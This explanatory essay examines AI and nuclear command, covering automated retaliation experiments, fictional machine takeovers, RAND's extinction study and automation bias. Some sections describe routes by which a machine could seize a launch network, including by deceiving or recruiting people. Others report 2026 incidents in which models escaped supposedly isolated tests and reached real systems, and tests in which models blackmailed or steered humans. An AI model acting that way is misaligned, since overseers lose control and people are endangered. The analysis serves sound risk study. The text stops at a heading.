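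Even a small risk of nuclear war can be enough to make a government give way in a dispute. For example, if a government thinks a nuclear war would be 50 times as bad as giving way, it would do better to give way whenever standing firm carried more than a 2% risk of war. An automatic system might raise the risk above that level because it would reliably carry out the threat, or because it might launch by accident. An accidental launch ought to worry the government that owns the system at least as much as the government being threatened.

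### Testing the idea on members of parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more believable. They preregistered their experiments, recording their predictions before they collected the data.

In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin is still in power, and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding much of the country's east. All participants first read an ambiguous threat in which Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them. He adds that Russia's sensors could detect such an attack, but he doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

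Participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of missiles or strike aircraft. In one form of the threat, Putin makes the final decision. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI will launch automatically if its sensors detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

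The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. After the ambiguous threat, 35% thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and aircraft despite the threat was 54% after the ambiguous threat and 45% after an explicit one.

Automation added to the effect. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. In the automated group, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% in the Putin group.

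The wording may have helped, because it told participants that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that phrase for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found automated threats more credible. The threats also seemed to make people more willing to back down, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

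In October 2024, 117 members of the UK parliament (MPs) took part in a version of the experiment that used the milder wording. Because the group was small, each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

| Average answer from MPs | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
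| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by accident | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Explicit threats again worked better than ambiguous ones, though by a smaller margin than among the public. Automated threats were not significantly more credible to MPs than threats that left the decision to Putin, but they were somewhat more effective, reducing support for crossing the line by about 9 percentage points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

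I wouldn't build a policy on that last result.

 

With 117 MPs, 9 percentage points is about ten people. The difference on the 7-point scale was 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04, so a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time if automation made no difference. Based on the paper's note on its results, this appears to have been a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

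The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at nearly 40%, yet on average they still leaned toward crossing the line. This is also odd, regardless of automation. Either they valued defending Estonia enormously, or they would not act on the percentages they gave in the survey.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a summary for general readers, says that automated threats were "more credible" and made respondents more willing to back down. The full results are more mixed. Results from the public samples support the claim about credibility, but the results from MPs do not. The evidence on backing down comes from the first public sample and the MPs.

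The scenario also assumes that Putin's enemy is certain the system is on, which he might struggle to achieve in reality. Nobody can see from outside whether software will wait for a person's approval, whereas a driver in a game of chicken can see the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window. A government could bluff by announcing an automatic system and quietly keeping an officer in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubts could weaken the threat.

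The experiments also do not test Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. That system is meant to deter a nuclear attack on the United States, and most people already expect the country to retaliate against such an attack. The imaginary system in the experiments is Putin's, and it protects a conquest and responds to conventional weapons. If automation makes threats more believable, it can help an aggressor as well as a defender.

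### The backlash

In the public samples, explicit threats made Russia seem more threatening, raised support for a significant increase in British defense spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. A Russian leader who won the standoff over Estonia could therefore face a better-armed Britain a few years later. In the first experiment, an automated threat did not provoke a significantly worse backlash than an explicit threat from Putin alone, perhaps because opinions of Russia could hardly fall further.

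Automation did make the public more afraid of an accident. In the first experiment, people's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake was more than 13 percentage points higher when a computer was in charge. MPs' estimates did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz think MPs may have more faith in the testing a government would do before turning on such a system.

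Fear of an accident could deter governments from building these systems, but by Schelling's logic it could also make the threat more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz write that their findings do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems," which could raise the risk of nuclear use and set off dangerous rivalries. They want governments to prepare for adversaries who may be tempted to adopt them, and they suggest international agreements to limit automation.

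### When the system would reduce the risk

A simple test shows how reliable an automatic system would have to be. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack in any year is 0.10%, and that the system would cut it to 0.05%. The system also adds a risk of its own, the chance that it will launch by mistake. Total risk falls only if the yearly chance of a mistaken launch is below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. (This counts a mistaken launch as being as bad as an attack, which seems fair if the other side would retaliate in full.)

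Halving the risk of attack is a generous assumption for a country that already has a strong second strike. If the system cut the risk only from 0.10% to 0.09%, its chance of a mistaken launch would have to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. If a rival responded by building a system that was equally prone to error and deterred nothing further, the limit for each system would fall from the original 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000.

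No operating record could show that a system meets this standard. Perimeter has been in service for almost 42 years without a known mistaken launch. But a system with a 1 in 100 chance of a mistaken launch each year, twenty times the limit of 1 in 2,000, would have about a 66% chance of getting through 42 years without one. Showing with 95% confidence, from the record alone, that the yearly chance is below the limit would take about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch. Perimeter's record also provides little evidence about automatic mode, which Russia may never have used.

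Engineers would instead have to estimate the chance of each failure and combine them. The Soviet conditions look strong by this method, because a false report of an explosion and a broken link to the leadership should rarely happen together. But a single real explosion could meet both conditions. If terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in Moscow, or a Russian weapon exploded there by accident, the sensors would correctly report it and the link to the leadership might well be broken. The only remaining barriers would be the leader's earlier authorization and, if the system was in automated mode, the officers in the bunker.

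Belyakov's proposal to switch the system on only in a crisis would reduce the time in which it could go wrong. But the system would be off in a surprise attack, and it would be on when conventional fighting or sabotage was most likely to cut communications.

### Submarines and people

The main alternative is to make sure enough weapons survive. Ellsberg says in an interview (Mecklin, 2018, *Daniel Ellsberg on dismantling the doomsday machine*) that the United States has been unable to disarm its rival with a first strike since the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union acquired a significant number of submarine-launched missiles. American submarines pose the same problem for Russia. Ellsberg also doubts that deterrence needs hundreds of weapons, and asks whether one, ten or thirty would do. If he is even roughly right, an attacker who expected to miss a few submarines would gain little from killing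 the president, and an automatic system would add little to the deterrent.

Submarines don't fully answer Lowther and McGiffin's argument, because a surviving crew still needs an order. Governments can deal with this by giving authority to people in advance. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated the power to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. A commander who opens one can still consider whether the government has really been destroyed.

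Ellsberg says that the United States delegated launch authority alarmingly far down the chain of command, which made it more likely that a rogue officer or a breakdown in communications could start a war. The government also kept the arrangement secret, so it did little to discourage an attack on Washington. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the mad general can send his bombers only because an emergency plan lets a lower commander order retaliation if an attack has killed the leadership. Ellsberg saw the film in 1964 with a military colleague, and they wondered how the filmmakers had learned so many details of the real system.

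The general would have had a harder time under the Soviet system in its automated mode. Its officers can't act on their own authority until sensors have recorded explosions and the link to the leaders has failed, and the machine can't launch until the officers agree. This combination protects against a mad officer and a faulty sensor better than either delegation or automation alone. It also gives an attacker little hope of escaping retaliation, so a government that feared a strike on its leaders could get most of the benefit Lowther and McGiffin want while leaving the final decision to people.

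Ellsberg would go further and not target the enemy's central command at all. Destroying it could leave scattered commanders with dozens or even hundreds of surviving weapons, and nobody able to order them all to stop. He says neither the American nor the Russian military has accepted this idea. An automatic system would make the problem worse, because a ceasefire requires someone on the other side who can agree to it.

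## Machines that take control of the arsenal

An automatic retaliation system carries out a decision that leaders made in advance. In another popular kind of story, the machine makes its own decisions and nobody can stop it. Brians finds in *The Causes of Nuclear War* that computer malfunctions start fewer fictional wars than people might suppose. Writers more often imagine a defense computer so intelligent that it takes control of humanity. His example is *Colossus* (1966), by D. F. Jones, a British novelist who had been a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War.

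### Colossus, Skynet and the Entity

In Jones's novel, the president of a future United States of North America hands control of the country's nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, and is glad to be rid of the burden. The government deliberately makes the transfer irreversible because it believes the world will be safer if an unemotional machine controls the weapons and nobody can tamper with it. Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree, but they cut the link in alarm when the computers begin exchanging ideas too fast for anyone to follow. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming missile until the link is restored. The governments give in, but two thousand Siberians die, according to Brians's *Annotated Bibliography*.

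Colossus wants to rule and believes its rule will improve humanity. Charles Forbin, the scientist in charge of the project, works with his Soviet counterpart on a plan to disable the warheads gradually during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, sets off a tampered warhead in its silo and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future describes Skynet, a network of defense computers that a company called Cyberdyne built for SAC and NORAD. It was "trusted to run it all," but it decided that every human was a threat and started a nuclear war. In the 1991 sequel, stealth bombers fly without crews, using Cyberdyne's computers, and perform perfectly. Congress then funds Skynet, which goes online on August 4, 1997, and removes human decisions from strategic defense. It becomes self-aware 25 days later. When its operators panic and try to shut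 it down, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back.

In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity takes over the nuclear control systems of one country after another without authorization, helped by undercover members of a doomsday cult. Once it has them all, it plans to launch the weapons and survive in a digital bunker in South Africa. The Entity does not run on any single computer, so the heroes cannot stop it by unplugging one. They recover a module from a sunken Russian submarine and trick the Entity into entering a small drive just before the launch.

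The Entity has to break in to take control of nuclear weapons, but in the other two stories governments give the machine its weapons and then find they can't take them back.

### A path to launch

A machine could take over a real arsenal only if it had a way to launch the weapons and a goal that controlling them would help it achieve, and if people failed to stop it.

A machine trying to take control of the arsenal would face several obstacles. Governments keep their launch networks apart from the public internet, and Hays notes that many parts of the American system were built on analog technology that engineers are only now replacing. A launch order needs valid codes, and at least two people have to act on it. The electronic locks on American weapons spread after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when it emerged that Air Force generals had authorized nuclear-armed bomber flights near Soviet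 borders without explicit approval from the president. The locks were meant to stop people, but a program would also need the code. The United States also kept NORAD, which assessed warnings, separate from SAC, which would have carried out a strike, whereas Skynet does both jobs.

Modernization is removing some of these obstacles. Digital equipment is faster and works better with other systems, but Hays warns that it brings weaknesses in networks and supply chains that the old equipment lacked or had in a different form. If software also checks codes and reroutes orders, as some proposals suggest, more of the path will depend on programs that few people can inspect.

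Even then, a crew would have to take the final step. Russia's command rockets are a partial exception, because only the officers in one bunker and the leader who authorizes them in advance could prevent a machine from launching the missiles in silos.

A machine could also get people to help it take control of the arsenal. The Entity relies on cultists, but people can also help without knowing it. The bomber crews in *Fail-Safe* obey an order because it looks genuine, and a leader could give a real order after receiving misleading advice.

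### What the 2026 incidents involved

In 2026, AI companies discovered that some of the barriers containing their models were weaker than they had thought. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

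In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some on websites of US federal, state and local agencies. The effects were minimal.

No nuclear system appears in these accounts, and a company's servers are much easier to reach than a launch network, so the incidents are poor evidence that an AI could fire a missile. They are better evidence that people can be wrong about whether a system is isolated. Anthropic believed that its test environment was closed and learned otherwise only when it reviewed the records.

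### A goal that control would serve

A machine could seek control of nuclear weapons without hating people, because almost any goal is easier to pursue if nobody dares to interfere, and nuclear weapons deter interference very effectively. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI therefore don't assume that it would be malicious. The fictional Colossus, for example, believes it is helping humanity.

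Firing the weapons is harder to explain, because a nuclear war would destroy the power stations, networks and technicians the machine needs. Skynet needs an army of robots and human slaves to survive afterward. Colossus mostly just threatens to fire, which is a better plan because it keeps its workforce alive. Its threats are also easier to believe than a government's, because it has no cities of its own to lose.

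Evidence about the goals of real models is mixed. In the July incidents, Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models were doing the task they had been given, usually in the false belief that their targets were part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models carried on after recognizing that it had reached a real system, while the newest stopped. (Anthropic cautions against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.)

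This resembles *WarGames* more than *The Terminator*. The WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, doesn't want power either, but it treats real missiles as part of a game. A machine can be dangerous without wanting power if it is wrong about whether it is in a simulation.

Other tests have found models acting against instructions. Researchers at Anthropic describe models that tried to protect another model or to steer a human coworker, and they earlier found models taking harmful actions in invented scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Kenneth Payne's wargames provide little evidence about whether a model would take control of an arsenal, because he had already put the models in charge of nuclear-armed states.

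### When people try to stop it

In the American system, a crew can prevent a launch by doing nothing. Colossus can fire by itself, so Forbin has to act to prevent a launch, while the computer watches him through cameras. A rule that people must take the final step therefore protects them even against a much cleverer machine, as long as it can't deceive them into taking that step.

If a machine did gain the power to launch nuclear weapons, people trying to shut it down would have to disable their own command network, which engineers had designed to survive an enemy's attack.

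People trying to retake an arsenal from a machine would have some advantages that an enemy lacks, because they would know where the equipment was and the weapons would still need them for maintenance. Forbin's plan relies on these advantages, and it might have worked against a computer that had fewer cameras or was less willing to destroy a city.

### How analysts rate the danger

The RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, considered an extreme version of the question in 2025. Its team asked whether AI could kill every human being by means of nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarizes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

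The team concluded that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The team thought engineered diseases and very powerful greenhouse gases were more plausible ways to cause human extinction, though still extremely difficult.

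According to Vermeer, an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction by any route: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of physical systems such as the means to launch missiles, hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and keep operating after society collapsed. He says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all these capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally."

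These findings offer limited reassurance about nuclear takeover. The team did not estimate how likely an AI was to gain control of the missiles, and deliberately set aside whether one would try. Extinction is also a very high threshold. Skynet leaves survivors who are still fighting decades later, and Colossus gets its way by destroying one large city. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) notes that the study still allows for considerable devastation if people give an AI a destructive aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

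Estimates of the overall danger from AI vary too widely to be of much use. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Both estimates cover any disaster that AI might cause. Someone could expect a catastrophe and still think a Skynet improbable, because a disease might be easier for a hostile machine to obtain than a nuclear arsenal.

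*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary on the website AI Frontiers, dismisses the takeover plot on political grounds. It argues that leaders who would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court nominee would never let one choose nuclear war, and that voters would punish any who tried. It adds that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

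This is a good argument against *Colossus*, in which a president gives up the weapons with relief. But the implication that leaders would never have considered this goes too far, because Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system before rejecting it. Published requests are also weak evidence about a secret program. The argument doesn't apply to the Entity, which takes control without permission.

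### Authority that people give away

The same commentary puts more emphasis on the danger from what people will do. It warns that AI feeds an arms race, makes it easier to misjudge an enemy and guides maneuvering missiles that could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10. The shorter window undermines its prediction that governments will keep machines out of the decision, because a leader who has five minutes instead of half an hour has more reason to let software make some of the judgments beforehand.

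Many analysts share this concern about people. The World Economic Forum (2018) introduced an earlier RAND paper on AI and nuclear war, published that year, by saying that the worry was computers that might "lead humans into making devastating decisions," not Hollywood's killer robots. The journalist Ross Andersen, in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, sees the danger in the temptation to automate command and control. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke identify six ways AI could make escalation more likely, which involve AI used around nuclear weapons or against them as well as inside the command system.

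These analysts prioritize gradual transfer because it requires only officials who want to save time, while a seizure requires an AI with abilities and motives that nobody has yet seen together. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. That rule does not cover the steps that come before authorization.

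Suppose that software begins by merging sensor data, as NORAD's Pathfinder does now. A few years later it also discards tracks it classifies as false. Then it ranks the president's options, and later it selects which officials to connect when a communication link fails. Each change saves time, and a person still approves every launch. But by the end, the president is choosing from a list that software wrote, based on a picture of the attack that software assembled, and no government ever decided to delegate that much.

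Taking the authority back would become harder every year. After two decades, most of the officers who knew how to assess the raw data would have retired. Unlike the government in *Colossus*, this one could still switch the software off, but it might be afraid to, because doing so in a crisis could leave the country unable to tell whether it was under attack.

In "The Defenders" (1953), Philip K. Dick imagined where such dependence could lead. Robots go on reporting a war that ended long ago. Their human masters have no other source of information and believe them, so the robots don't need to seize anything.

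### The case for taking a takeover seriously

People who fear a loss of control can accept nearly all of this and still object to worrying about delegation instead of takeover, because gradual delegation would give a hostile machine the access it needs. In the 1991 film, automated bombers succeed first, then Congress votes, and Skynet rebels after that.

They can also object to the way skeptics combine the conditions. It is tempting to treat a path to launch, a dangerous goal and a failure to stop the machine as three separate unlikely events. If each had a 10% chance and they were unrelated, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. But a single very capable AI could make all of them more likely at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an AI, and that it would raise the chance of each condition to 60%. Each condition could still have a 10% chance overall, but the chance of all three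 would be about 2%, more than twenty times higher. (The numbers are invented, and only the size of the difference matters.)

The behavior of current models is also limited evidence, since the fear is about more capable ones. But that makes the fear hard to test, and it doesn't explain why a more capable machine would choose the most heavily guarded weapons. RAND's results suggest that it would have other options.

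The disagreement matters less for nuclear policy than it might seem. AI Frontiers calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic" and would rather limit the missiles that shorten decision times. Yet requiring people to physically carry out every launch adds little burden where crews already do so, and it would obstruct an overeager modernization program as well as an AI like Colossus. Vermeer's first suggestion, to have fewer nuclear weapons, does not involve software and would help whichever side is right.

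## What a human in the loop can and cannot prevent

In Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a nuclear missile is less than twenty minutes from Chicago, and American satellites have not shown who launched it. Two interceptors from Alaska fail to stop it. The film replays these minutes three times, following staff in the White House Situation Room, then officers at STRATCOM, then the president. The head of STRATCOM urges the president to strike America's rivals before they can take advantage of the attack. A deputy national security adviser begs him to wait. An officer stands by with the book of war plans, and the president complains that he has had only one briefing on this. The film ends before he announces his choice.

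No computer in the film has the authority to launch anything, and the United States has a human in the loop to approve every step. This prevents a launch nobody ordered, but it doesn't help the president identify the attacker, give him another hour to decide or make him calmer.

### What a person adds

The case for human control consists of several arguments, and some have much better evidence than others.

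People know things that nobody has entered into the system. Stanislav Petrov, for example, considered whether an American attack made sense at the time. The strike on the school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran more recently showed how much context matters. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that outdated data in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI command software, probably led to the strike. According to the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note saying that the building was a school. Anyone from the neighborhood could have said so without a note, but the officers who reviewed the targets were not from there, so having people in the loop did not supply the missing knowledge.

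People can also doubt data that look wrong. This argument for keeping a human in the loop has the best historical support, because officers dismissed the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 within minutes. But the record is biased toward successes, because a nuclear war started by a false alarm would have left few historians to record the failure. The officers could also consult other sensors or operators, so their success is evidence that doubt helps when people can check a second source.

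Moral restraint is harder to demonstrate. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview, the former White House official Chris McGuire says humanity has not crossed the barrier of nuclear use since 1945, and argues that only a human should decide whether to cross it. Conscience may explain some of that restraint, but so may fear of retaliation, and people did order the two bombings in 1945. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) offers some indirect support from psychology, citing research in which people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. This bias would be a flaw in many jobs, but it is useful in an officer facing a doubtful missile warning.

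Accountability might make people careful, since a commander who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to check first. This works well when courts or voters would still be there to punish the mistake, but a president who expects most of the country to be dead within the hour has less reason to fear them. Accountability probably does more good earlier, among the officials who choose the software and approve the tests.

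The last argument for keeping a human in the loop is that people are slow, which leaves time to correct a false warning. In June 1980, NORAD's correction came a minute after SAC had sent its crews to their aircraft. If software had been able to turn the first warning directly into a launch, that correction might have come too late. But engineers could also delay a machine with a timer, so this argument supports a slow process whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

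### The case against relying on people

In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and substituted a wrong one. A rule that people should be ready to overrule the machine would have permitted both this mistake and Petrov's correct decision to distrust his computer.

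People also get tired and frightened. Zbigniew Brzezinski was asleep when an alarm reached him at three in the morning. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, says he isn't much comforted that a human would make the final decision, since by then a stressed president might have five minutes to choose a war plan.

The American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The two-person rule for launch crews protects against one member who is confused or malicious, but the only protection against a president who is drunk, ill or furious is that officers might question the order.

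Machines may also become better than people at more of this work. John Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, the program behind the Pentagon's targeting software, expects AI to match or exceed human performance at a growing number of national security tasks, and says people will always be highly fallible. He still wants a human to decide, because he thinks machines can't replicate causal reasoning, common sense, emotional awareness or moral judgment. That is a risky basis for a permanent rule, because if future systems can do some of these things, the case for human control will need a different justification.

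McGuire considers a ban on all AI in NC3 "profoundly wrong," because AI could greatly improve warning and detection, but he insists that the president must make the first decision to use a nuclear weapon. Once nuclear weapons have been launched, he expects governments to delegate many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. On this view, keeping a human in the loop helps prevent a nuclear war from starting but may do much less to limit one.

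### Would a more accurate machine be good enough?

A machine could judge attack warnings more accurately than a president and still launch by mistake more often. Suppose each judges 10,000 simulated warnings, half of which represent real attacks. The president gets 95% right and the machine 99%. Of the president's 500 errors, 490 might be failures to recognize a real attack and 10 might be mistaken launches. The machine's 100 errors might divide evenly, which would mean 50 mistaken launches, five times as many as the president's.

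For a country with a secure second strike, a mistaken launch is much worse than a failure to recognize an attack. A president who fails to recognize an attack can still retaliate after the missiles land, but nobody can undo a mistaken launch. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure, because it counts both errors equally.

Engineers could require stronger evidence before the machine reports an attack, until it did better than the president at avoiding both false alarms and missed attacks. In most jobs, that would be reason enough to use it. When a program that reads medical scans makes mistakes, doctors find them and engineers correct the program, so after a few years a hospital has good reason to trust it. A launch program could not earn trust this way, because engineers might not get a chance to correct it after its first serious mistake.

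Testing the system in advance would also be difficult. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 false alarms would lead to a launch, engineers would need to see the system handle about 3,000 of them without a mistake. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the United States had four alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference. At that rate, 3,000 alarms would take more than 1,100 years. Simulated alarms are quicker to produce, but they test only the situations their designers imagined.

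Supporters of automation can fairly reply that nobody has tested people to this standard either, so it would be a double standard to require proof of the machine but not of the president. If officers have correctly dismissed, say, ten serious false alarms in a row, they could still be fooled by as many as one in four.

A government could require both the machine and the president to agree before a launch. Suppose the president would order a launch after 1 in 100 false alarms, and the machine after 1 in 1,000.

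| Who must approve a launch | Mistaken launches per 100,000 false alarms |
|---|---|
| President alone | 1,000 |
| Machine alone | 100 |
| Both, with unrelated errors | 1 |
| Both, but the president accepts 90% of the machine's mistaken recommendations | 90 |

*(Illustrative figures.)*

Even a president who makes ten times as many mistakes as the machine would cut mistaken launches by 99%, provided that the two err independently. The machine's better accuracy is therefore a good argument for giving it a veto, but not for removing the president. But requiring both to agree would prevent a launch whenever either of them missed a real attack. This would matter much more to a government that relied on launching before incoming missiles landed than to one that could wait.

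In the last row, however, the president usually defers to the machine, and almost all the benefit disappears even though the president still approves every launch.

### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias can get worse as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software could therefore reduce the total number of errors but make each remaining one harder for a person to catch.

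An organization can also build deference to automated systems into its procedures. During the Iraq war in 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. More vigilant operators might have helped, but someone had also chosen that default.

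Time pressure makes checking harder. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with twenty people, the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that once took hours or days to get. This is far more efficient, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

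American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of that war. US Central Command reviewed targets before the operation, so nobody outside the military knows how long each one took. If one officer had approved them all in turn over 24 hours, each would have received about 86 seconds. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether staff carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind the targets. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target, according to Keating. The change may help, but it does not add a human check where one may have been missing.

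Accounts differ on how operators used Israel's Lavender system, which identifies suspected Hamas members. The magazine *+972* reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices early in the Gaza war, despite an error rate of up to 10%. Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, operators who accepted a 10% error rate were following a rule rather than trusting the computer too much, and blaming automation bias would overlook the commanders, who were most responsible.

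Software can also limit what is left for a human to decide. In the ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, imagines a president approving "option 1A," after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack the individual targets. The president would approve the plan but not each strike. No American nuclear weapon works like this today, and Vaddi is thinking perhaps thirty years ahead.

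The loss of an independent source is the hardest problem to detect. Shanahan worries that software outside NC3, such as an image-recognition program or a language model that summarizes intelligence, could influence a nuclear decision without the decision-makers knowing. For example, an adviser might show the president a satellite assessment and an intelligence summary that agree. If the same model had helped prepare both, the second would add very little, and even a careful president who asked for confirmation could be misled if the model had made the same mistake in both.

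### Nine thousand people and a picture of an airplane

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people give up their own judgment on a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China, they surveyed only city residents. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

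After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct.

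Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted them about half the time, so they probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements.

Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People who were better at the task also switched less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

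These results don't establish that a quarter of people trust AI too much. Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and the main analysis counts every switch. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. For someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart, listening to a well-tested adviser is reasonable. (The adviser was actually no better than a coin toss, but participants had no way to know this.)

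Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

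This is encouraging evidence, but not proof, that military training helps. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the students' 52%, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap between the groups on the test remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but other differences between cadets and students could explain some of it.

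Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading. The cadets' result covers 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they should have received any AI advice, including advice that matched their own answer. The paper therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting correct advice even when they answered correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer.

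Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Such trust is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Officers who learn to trust well-tested systems will depend on whoever decides how much testing is enough.

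A president would have a harder task than either group. In the easier rounds, participants could compare the advice with a picture of the aircraft, but a president can't check by sight whether a missile is on its way. The experiment also did not measure whether people miss something because the software gave no alert, a mistake that would matter if a warning system failed to report a real attack.

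### The Chinese ship

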